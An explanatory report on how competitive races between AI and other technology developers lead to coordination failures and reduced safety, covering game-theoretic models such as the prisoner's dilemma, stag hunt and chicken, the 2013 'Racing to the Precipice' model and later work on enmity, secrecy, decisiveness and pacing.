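# Competitive races as a cause of coordination failure in technology development

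## What are a race and a coordination failure?

A technology race is a contest in which several parties try to build the same powerful thing and each loses something by being slower than the others. The parties, called "developers" here, may be companies, states or research teams. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often explain risky conduct by such a race. Testing a system takes time, the argument goes, and a developer that stops to test may lose to one that does not, so all of them test less than any of them would like. The result would be a coordination failure, which is an outcome that all parties rank below another they could have reached together. Much of this explanation's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone to be reckless or stupid. That is also a reason for caution, because a developer that would have cut the same corners without a rival can offer the same explanation.

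Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives the argument a checkable form.

### Two developers, three games

In a simple model, two developers are building the same kind of system. Each chooses once between two policies, "careful" (test thoroughly, release late) and "race" (release as soon as the system runs). They choose simultaneously, and nobody can enforce an agreement between them. Each payoff is a number showing how much a developer likes an outcome overall, counting money, prestige and its share of the harm from any accident. Higher numbers are better. The table gives three sets of payoffs for the same two choices. Where only one developer races, the racer's payoff comes first.

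| Game | Both careful | One races, the other is careful | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Both careful; both race |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | One races, the other is careful (either way round) |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. It is named after the mathematician John Nash. One can find the equilibria by checking, for each outcome, whether either developer would have preferred a different choice given the other's choice.

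In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival is careful gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by being careful and 2 by racing. Racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival more doesn't change the choice. Both race and get 2 each, though both could have had 3. Neither can fix this alone, because a developer that goes back to being careful drops from 2 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation who were thinking about military strategy, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners and a prosecutor to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

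Swapping the two best payoffs makes shared care worth 4 and racing past a careful rival worth 3. A developer might have these preferences if it would rather see two sound systems than win with an unsound one. Care is now the better response to a careful rival (4 against 3), but racing is still the better response to a racing rival (2 against 1). There are therefore two equilibria, shared care and a race, and both developers prefer shared care. This game is called the assurance game or the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who will eat well if they all stay at their posts but will lose the stag if one runs off after a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied it to states and their weapons, with mutual disarmament as the stag. In Jervis's account, the hunters can fail even though they all want the stag. One may fear that another doesn't understand the situation,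 will impulsively chase a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the party, and voicing that fear gives the others more reason to leave.

Let p be the probability that the rival will be careful. The expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing, so being careful is better when p is above one half. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff to a careful developer whose rival races. If that payoff falls from 1 to 0, p must exceed two thirds. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Allocation, Distribution, and Policy*, find the same two-thirds threshold for two farmers who can each either plant a crop or wait and steal the other's. A farmer who thinks the other is equally likely to plant or steal will steal, although both would do better if both planted.

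Chicken takes its name from the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the payoff for mutual racing, which is now 0 to each developer, perhaps because two rushed systems bring on an accident that ruins both firms. Against a racer it is now better to be careful (1 against 0), while against a careful rival it is still better to race (4 against 3). This gives two equilibria in which one developer races and the other gives way, and each would prefer to be the one that races. The danger is that both race, each expecting the other to give way. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each developer in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to race (the stag hunt has one as well). With these payoffs, both then race one time in four, and each developer averages 2, a point less than if both had been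 careful.

The choices are identical in all three games, and only the payoffs have moved. Bowles and Chen make the point with two regions of the world, North and South, that must each decide whether to limit their emissions. Scholars have modelled that problem as each of the three games, and one formula covers them all. Written for developers, with shared care set at zero, it is:

payoff = α × (I race) + β × (my rival races) + γ × (we both race)

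Each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The prisoner's dilemma in the table has α = 1, β = −2 and γ = 0. Chicken has the same α and β, but γ = −2. The stag hunt has α = −1, β = −3 and γ = 2. By racing, a developer gains α if the rival is careful and α + γ if the rival races. These gains are +1 and +1 in the prisoner's dilemma, +1 and −1 in chicken, and −1 and +1 in the stag hunt. Two people can agree on every fact about the companies and still disagree about which game they are playing, because they put different values on winning and on disaster.

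β is the damage that each developer does to the other by racing. It does not affect either developer's choice, because neither can change its rival's decision by changing its own. Economists call such uncounted harm to others an externality, a term that also covers uncounted benefits. CORE Econ's *Social interactions and economic outcomes* gives the example of a patient who takes antibiotics carelessly and feels better, but helps breed resistant bacteria that kill someone else. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that races gains 1 and reduces its rival's payoff by 2. The table leaves out users and bystanders, so an outcome that suits both developers may still be bad for everyone else.

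All of this assumes a multipolar setting, in which several developers decide independently and none can dictate to the rest. A single owner of both projects would choose care in all three games, because that gives the highest combined payoff. Bowles and Chen address why two developers could not simply agree. They answer that two-player tables stand in for much larger groups. They cite David Hume's remark that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people hardly can. The number of leading AI developers lies between these two cases.

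### What counts as a coordination failure

Economists use "coordination failure" in a strict sense and a loose one. The strict sense is used in work on unemployment. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, describe economies that have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, and that get stuck in a poor one because no single party gains by moving first. In their model, this can happen only if each party's best response to others doing more of an activity is to do more of it too. In the formula for developers, this condition means that γ is positive, which is true only in the stag hunt.

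A bank run is the textbook case of coordination failure. It makes sense for a depositor to leave money in the bank while most others do, and to withdraw it once most others withdraw. Tyran's encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* attributes such failures to uncertainty about what others will do, not to conflicting interests. He therefore classes the prisoner's dilemma as a cooperation problem. When the parties reach no equilibrium, he prefers the term "miscoordination", which fits the head-on crash in chicken. In Tyran's strict sense, mutual racing counts as a coordination failure in only one of the three games.

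"Stuck" here means that no party can get out alone. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought Nash's idea of equilibrium was too individualistic. According to an account passed on by Bowles and Chen, Nash replied that "it's the American way". Von Neumann's objection was that people sometimes act together, as workers do when they strike.

The loose sense does not require several equilibria. Bowles and Chen apply the term whenever parties who act separately end up with an outcome that is worse for at least one of them, and better for none, than another possible outcome. CORE Econ likewise counts the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture by each adding more cattle. That is usually a prisoner's dilemma with many players, because each herder gains from adding a cow whatever the others do.

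From here on, this report uses "coordination failure" in the loose sense, with the slightly stronger condition that all parties would prefer the alternative. Mutual racing then qualifies in all three games, but the lopsided equilibria of chicken do not, because the developer that gets 4 would not prefer the alternative. The drawback of the loose sense is that it gives one name to different problems, which some writers object to. A believable promise to be careful can solve a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would gain by breaking it.

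### A race, and racing without one

A race is a set of incentives that makes going faster each party's best choice, while racing means going as fast as possible, whether or not the incentives reward it. The prisoner's dilemma is a race whatever the developers believe. The stag hunt becomes a race when each developer expects the other to race. In chicken, racing is never the best reply to a rival that races, so if both developers race, at least one has misjudged the other. "Race dynamics" usually means the process in which each party speeds up or cuts safety because its rivals do or might.

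Observers can see parties racing, but they have to infer whether the parties are in a race from what each would gain and lose, which the parties themselves may never have worked out. Jervis gives the example of a British army memorandum of 1903, in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. He compared the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. Matching Russia would be expensive but leave Britain otherwise no worse off, while failing to match it would leave Britain much worse off, so he concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither country built. If both governments would have liked that best, they were in a stag hunt, and diplomacy might have saved the money. If each wanted its railway whatever the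 other did, they were in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Nicholson's reasoning leads to building in either case, so a party's haste is weak evidence about its incentives, even when it points to a rival. Whether AI development meets the definition of a race is a separate, disputed question.

The idea is much older than AI and has several sources, of which arms races are the best known. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other in the years before 1914, and Jervis uses their rivalry to explain the security dilemma in international politics, in which many of the things one state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A British navy large enough to protect the shipping lanes was also large enough to seize German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. The quarrel over the hydrogen bomb was about how dangerous it would be to come second. Advocates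 of a crash programme thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, while opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive even that.

Economists study a milder kind of race, the patent race. The firm that finishes first gets the patent, and a runner-up that spent just as much may get nothing. Each firm's extra spending lowers the others' chances of winning, which is an externality, so the firms together can spend more on speed than the invention is worth. Unlike an arms race, which can continue as long as the parties can pay for it, a patent race ends when one firm gets the patent.

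The idea of a "race to the bottom", in which competitors lower their standards, comes from the study of regulation. Around 1890 New Jersey began to use permissive corporate law and low fees to attract companies, and Delaware copied it. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court described this contest in a 1933 opinion. Later writers extended the idea to taxes, labour law and pollution rules, though scholars still argue about how often governments behave this way. People who speak of an AI race tend to combine three kinds of race, one driven by fear, one for a single prize and one that lowers standards, but it is not obvious that one industry has to show all three.

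Anyone who says that race dynamics make AI less safe is making three claims, any of which could be false while the others hold. The first is that rivalry lowers safety by leading developers to take risks they would not take without close competitors. The second is that AI developers are in such a rivalry, so that their incentives, and not just their habits or their beliefs about one another, favor speed over care. The third is that the rivalry is a cause, which requires that events would have gone differently without it.

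## Why would developers who all want safety cut it to win?

In the games above, each developer has only two policies and all start level. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets safety vary by degrees and lets some developers be more capable than others. This short report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, became the starting point for several later models. It models how much danger developers accept even though they would all rather build a safe AI than a dangerous one.

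### The 2013 model

In the model, n developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, the speed it could reach with no precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each developer then picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. The developer with the highest score wins.

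Only the winner's safety matters after that. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a shared disaster, a catastrophe that ends the game for every party. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, while a disaster is worth 0 to all. Here e is enmity, which is how much a developer loses when a rival succeeds instead of it. At e = 0 a developer doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster.

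The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a developer's score by 1. If µ is 10, that is only a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible developers, so it rarely changes the result. If µ is one half, the weakest possible developer can beat the strongest possible rival that keeps all its precautions by dropping slightly more than half of its own. The worked example below uses µ = 2, so that capability and risk-taking both matter, and e = 1, which makes the race very hostile.

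### How much safety each developer chooses

Suppose that no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to develop. Because the developers have no information that distinguishes them, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n developers wins with probability 1/n.

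Now let one of them cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so swapping one for the other gains it es, and the cut brings an expected gain of εes/µ. The price is extra danger in the races that it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Developers keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the price, and they stop at

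s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two developers in the worked example, s is 1 and there is no risk. With five, each developer has only one chance in five of being the winner whose safety matters, so a cut costs it less. Safety drops to 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 0.6.

If each developer knows its own capability but not the others', safety depends on that capability, x. Suppose everyone sets safety at the same fraction k of its capability, so that scores equal (1 − k)x. A developer then wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Cutting safety by ε carries it past rivals with up to ε/(1 − k) more capability, and its chance of winning rises by that amount times (n − 1)x^(n−2)/µ^(n−1). Each extra win is again worth es, which is now ekx. The price is ε times the probability that it would have won anyway. Setting gain equal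 to price, most terms cancel and leave ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so that

s = x / (1 + e(n − 1))

with the same ceiling of 1. Capable developers are safer here, because they expect to win without taking risks. With two developers at e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. The better of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With five developers the winner is more capable on average (5/3), but the fraction falls to a fifth, and the risk is 2/3.

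When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two matters. Call the leader's lead Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ, because it has to make up the lead out of its own precautions. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It gives up the chase if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

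s = Δ/e

or full safety if the lead is larger than e. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity were half as large, the same lead would allow twice the safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add the runner-up's own choice, (1 − e)Δ/e, which brings its score exactly level with the leader's. The leader would lose if it were any more careful.

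In the worked example, the lead averages 2/3 with two developers and 1/3 with five. The lead is large enough for the leader to choose full safety in one race out of four with two developers, and in one out of 32 with five. Averaging over all possible leads gives the bottom row of this table.

| What developers know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk with two developers | Risk with five developers |
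|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only their own | x / (1 + e(n − 1)) | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 5/12 | 0.67 |

In every row, the most capable developer wins, as it would have if everyone had been fully safe, so the safety cuts add danger without changing who wins. If five developers know nothing about capabilities, full safety by all would give each a one-in-five chance of the prize, worth 0.2, while the race is worth only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to each. All five would prefer full safety, but each would break a promise to keep to it, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because at s = 1 a small cut of ε gains ε/2 and loses only ε/5.

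When everyone knows who is ahead, the outcome is a coordination failure only if e is below 1. At e = 1, a runner-up gets nothing whether the leader's AI is safe or not, so it has no reason to want a safer race. An e below 1 is probably more realistic, since few companies can believe that a rival's working product is as bad as a catastrophe.

### Enmity, numbers and knowledge

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. With five developers and µ = 2, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the three risks from 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67 to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.45. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues show that a binding promise to share the winner's profits works like lowering enmity.

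Goodwill doesn't remove all of the danger, though. When two developers know only their own capabilities and µ is 2, the risk falls towards 1/12 as enmity approaches zero. A weak developer that raised its safety would risk losing to a rival that was even weaker and less careful. Although it hardly minds who gets the prize, it keeps its safety low to stop that rival from winning.

A higher µ also lowers the risk in all three cases, but the technology mostly determines µ. Armstrong and colleagues can only suggest steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety gives a developer little advantage.

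Adding developers raises the risk when none of them knows any developer's capability, including its own, and when all of them know everyone's. When everyone's capability is known, the risk rises because the top two developers are likely to be closer together. If developers know only their own capabilities, adding more can lower the risk, provided that capability matters enough. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two developers to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak developers take risks under these conditions and a weak developer is less likely to come first out of five than out of two. If the same developers could see each other's capabilities, the same change would raise the risk from about 10% to 22%. Splitting up an industry would therefore help only if the resulting developers didn't know each other's capabilities, which is hard to arrange when their staff used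 to be colleagues.

Armstrong and his co-authors were most surprised to find that the race is at least as safe when no developer knows any capabilities, even its own, as when developers know their own or everyone's. Whether secrecy (knowing only their own) or openness (knowing everyone's) is safer depends on enmity, e. At e = 1, secrecy is at least as safe as openness. With two developers, e = 0.2 and µ = 1, openness is much safer, with a risk of 19%, compared with 44% under secrecy.

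This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a contest between two developers that involves luck. A developer's probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and m, which they call decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead turns into a win. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99.8% at m = 60. The 2013 model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

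Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because cutting corners gains little when the result is mostly chance. It also affects whether secrecy makes the race safer. Developers who can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. The second effect is larger only when m is high, meaning that a small lead in capability nearly decides the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge above m = 6 and safer below it. The 2013 model therefore supports AI developers hiding their progress from each other only if small leads in AI are that decisive.

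Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high for a technology that improves on an existing one, and low when nobody knows which path will work. They read the atomic bomb project as a case of rising m. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it then spent more on the project and worked faster. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain the extra spending and speed without a rise in m.

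The other examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give have a similar weakness. They use the missile race of the late 1950s to show the danger of secrecy when a rival seems far ahead. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without demonstrating how many it had, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik is their example of the danger of openness when a rival is close. After its very public launch in October 1957, the United States put up its own satellite within four months. Each combination has only one case, and both cases are better evidence of haste than of how much safety anyone gave up.

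### One winner, one finish line, one choice

In the 2013 model, the loser cannot cause harm. In real programmes, even developers who end up losing run many risky tests along the way. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety, every developer becomes less careful, because its precautions slow it down as much as before but now provide only part of the protection. At full enmity, if no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own, and the loser's care counts as much as the winner's, the level of safety developers choose can fall by half.

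The model also assumes a single race, so a developer that comes second gets 1 − e and has no later race to enter. AI companies release one system after another and earn money from each, so losing one round need not ruin them, which should lower enmity. But if an early lead makes later leads easier to get, the loser of a round also loses some of the value of all the later ones. The model can represent either case only by changing e, and it provides no basis for deciding whether to raise or lower it.

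The assumption that each developer chooses its safety level s only once may be the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues describe developers gradually cutting safety in response to each other, but calculate only the levels at which they stop. A developer in the model cannot slow down if it discovers midway that its system is more dangerous than it thought. It also cannot reward rivals for being careful or punish them for rushing, as developers do in models with repeated moves.

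*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race that unfolds over time. Two states learn about a technology at an uncertain pace. In each period, each state decides whether to use the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that uses it also chooses how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version makes that state more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

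Stafford and colleagues reach a different result from the 2013 model on close races. In that model, a tie is the most dangerous position when capabilities are public, because Δ is zero and so is the leader's safety. Stafford and colleagues find that risk rises as the laggard catches up only if enmity is moderate or the laggard is so weak that it waits. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a dangerous version because it has no other way to win, and the risk falls as it catches up. They compare it to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating.

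The two models differ because the laggard can gamble only in the later one, by using its risky version while the leader is still waiting. In the 2013 model, the leader prevents this by cutting safety just enough to stay in front. Someone who wants to lower the risk by widening the leader's lead has to decide which model is closer to the truth, because in a hostile race a wider lead could push the laggard to gamble.

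### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. If better techniques halved the speed lost to full safety, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, and the risk would fall or stay at zero. In this model, research into such techniques therefore never increases the risk.

Stafford and colleagues find that safety techniques can also do harm, through what they call risk compensation. In a made-up example, the most powerful version of a technology has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, so both sides settle for a weaker version with a 5% chance. A new technique then halves the danger of the powerful version to 20%. That may be low enough to tempt one side to use it, which would raise the risk everyone faces from 5% to 20%. Once the powerful version is in use, further improvements do lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that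 improvements start to lower the risk sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will use dangerous versions anyway and have less restraint to lose. Their argument is a stronger objection to techniques that make a dangerous system just safe enough to use than to techniques that make it very safe.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that, in its model, cheaper computing power reduces safety if the effort needed to make a system safe grows fast enough with the system's performance. In the same model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer lets it win with any desired level of safety. This matches the 2013 formula, in which safety grows with the lead.

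Another doubt is whether a developer must fall behind in order to be safer. AI companies divide their chips among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that companies can take chips for safety research from the customers' share without delaying new capabilities. In Gan's illustrative calculation, doing so reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result of the best rule tested that also slows capability research.

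Safety measures can still slow a developer down, however. Gan's developer has a stock of chips that is already committed, so losing customers doesn't reduce what it can buy later. A company that buys next year's chips with this year's revenue would be slowed later by the lost sales. Some precautions also take time no matter who pays for them, such as holding back a finished system for three months of tests.

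### Splitting an industry among more firms

Adding a developer to the 2013 model also adds another random capability, so the best developer gets better at the same time as the competition gets closer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates these effects with a model in which the industry's total resources can stay fixed while the number of firms changes. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that the AGI it builds is catastrophic. When the same total resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed, so the industry as a whole goes faster and the AGI it produces is more likely to be catastrophic.

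They also find a critical number of firms above which safety falls so far that a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns negative. The firms race anyway, because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by someone else. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article offers this as an explanation for why company leaders warn the public about AI while spending billions on it. Simpler motives could also explain this, and a model can only show that the warnings and the spending are consistent with each other.

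The same threshold matters for policies that limit resources. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. Restricting chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few firms. The model does not establish which side of the threshold today's AI industry is on.

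Models differ on whether the threat of a large enough catastrophe would stop firms that race even when they expect to lose by it. In the 2013 model, enmity (e) is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, so doubling the loss from a disaster halves e and makes every developer more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy, because it appears in everyone's payoff and cancels out of the comparison between going now and waiting. The results differ because higher stakes give a developer more reason to be careful if it thinks its own care changes the total risk, but not if it thinks a rival will run the same risk anyway.

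A developer may hurry because it wants the prize, or because most of the harm from its haste would fall on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure these two motives separately. In the calculation, three racing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the probability is about 4%. Removing the prize before the other motive closes more than 90% of that gap. The figure depends on the order because removing either motive weakens the other. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize's average share drops to 44%.

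These percentages are less informative than they look. Gan had no independent measure of how strongly companies respond to the prize, and instead chose the value that makes them put half of their chips into capability research. The calculation therefore attributes to the prize all the haste that nothing else in the model explains, including any that comes from habit or overconfidence in real companies.

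Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow down to the pace of the common rule. The 2013 finding that knowledge is dangerous concerns a different situation, in which developers learn how capable their rivals are but can still pull ahead by cutting safety. Companies that share every finding immediately gain nothing from haste, because none can pull ahead, and each one's research adds to the danger of the systems they all hold. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late and omit some of the research. A developer that publishes its test scores but keeps its methods secret is closer to the 2013 case.

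## When does rivalry force developers to race, and when does it allow restraint?

Unlike the developers in the 2013 model, real ones can slow down, see whether a rival slows down too, and speed up again if it doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study such a race and find that two developers who care only about their own profits will sometimes hold back without a regulator or a contract, and that greater danger makes this more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a shared catastrophe deters nobody, however large it is. Each result follows from its model's assumptions, so those assumptions must differ.

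### A race without a finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Capability is the total of past speed, so a year at half speed adds as much as six months of racing. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and public institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. Pacing means keeping capability growth at g.

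No disaster can occur while both developers are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one is above it, a disaster may occur at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster occurs, so a hazard of 0.9 means a probability of about 0.9% in each hundredth of a unit of time. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the system that crossed the threshold still exists, but the danger ends when the threshold rises to that system's level.

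This race has no finish line, unlike the 2013 race, and both developers earn profits throughout. A developer's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races. Since α is larger than β, profits grow at α − β when both race. Developers discount future profits at rate r, so a higher r means less patience. They ignore harm to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if developers counted it.

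If the hazard grows with distance, a race that starts at the threshold gets more dangerous as it goes on. Fudenberg and Koh compare races by their effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing forever from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

### Three ranges of danger

A developer that paces gives up 1 − g of its speed, so its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α. If its rival also paces, the rival does it less damage, and the developer recovers (1 − g)β of that growth. Restraint therefore costs (1 − g)(α − β) when both developers pace and (1 − g)α when only one does. Developers' behaviour changes where the effective hazard passes each of these costs.

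If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is so small that both developers prefer racing to pacing together. Each can secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so they will not pace forever. Since both prefer this race, it isn't a coordination failure between them by the definition used here, even if the public, whose losses they ignore, would be far better off with pacing.

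Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, a developer gains from restraint only if its rival also shows restraint. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and both developers prefer pacing. Above (1 − g)α, a developer in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both developers to race from every position. Pacing is still an equilibrium.

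Fudenberg and Koh's example has α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. A stream of profit that grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) times its current level, and a hazard adds to the discount rate. Pacing together is therefore worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. With an effective hazard of 0.9, racing together is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345. The table also applies these formulas to a lower and a higher hazard. Its fourth column shows what a developer with a small lead gets if it paces until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout.

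| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone for a while | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.379 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing; pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.307 | Pacing |

At 0.9, both developers would gain if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. The leader in the example starts exactly on the threshold at a capability of 0.20, with its rival at 0.10. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing immediately. If the rival instead joins it in pacing, the leader gets 0.370.

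The leader can't tell the two cases apart until the rival catches up, because the rival races to catch up in both, so the leader has to act on its expectations. Slowing down risks about 0.005 to gain 0.025, so on these numbers the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace after catching up. In the middle range, a race can continue because each developer is sure that the other will never stop, and a fairly small doubt about that can be enough to end it.

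Only a leader can lower the danger by slowing down. If the developers are level and one slows, the hazard still depends on the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh find that falling behind can still protect a developer, because the rival then controls the danger alone and would lose its own profits in a disaster, so it has reason to be careful. They use this argument to cap the probability of disaster by any given date, provided that developers discount heavily enough (r above α) and g is above one half.

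Even the pacing equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety. Developers above the threshold pause only when safety work is close enough behind. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, two level developers will wait for the threshold only if it will reach them within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so they race forever. A leader that starts above the threshold may also race further above it before pausing to let its rival catch up, as Fudenberg and Koh show with g = 0.9 and an effective hazard of 0.2018, just over the upper cutoff of 0.2. An industry that starts to worry late may therefore have no reason to slow down, even though the same rules would have kept it at the threshold if it had started there.

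### Patience, faster safety work and hidden models

A patient developer gives more weight to the higher hazards later in a race. In the example, where the hazard grows in proportion to distance, lowering r from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12. This is above the upper cutoff, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to race. If the hazard were the same at every distance, patience would not affect which equilibria exist.

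Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs because a pacing developer gives up less speed. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers them from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. Faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, since a racing developer pulls away from the threshold more slowly, and this tempts developers to race. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is the weaker effect in the example, where the effective hazard falls by 15%, to about 0.77, while the cutoffs fall by 20%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that risk compensation never becomes the stronger effect as long as each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the step before. Their proof does not cover hazards that accelerate with distance. When the hazard grows in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work moves almost as fast as a racing developer, provided the hazard grows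 slowly enough.

The model so far assumes that each developer can see exactly how capable the other is. AI companies usually have more capable models in-house than they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a model stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, before its developer deploys it. To sustain pacing, each developer paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, then races forever. This threat is believable in the middle range because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

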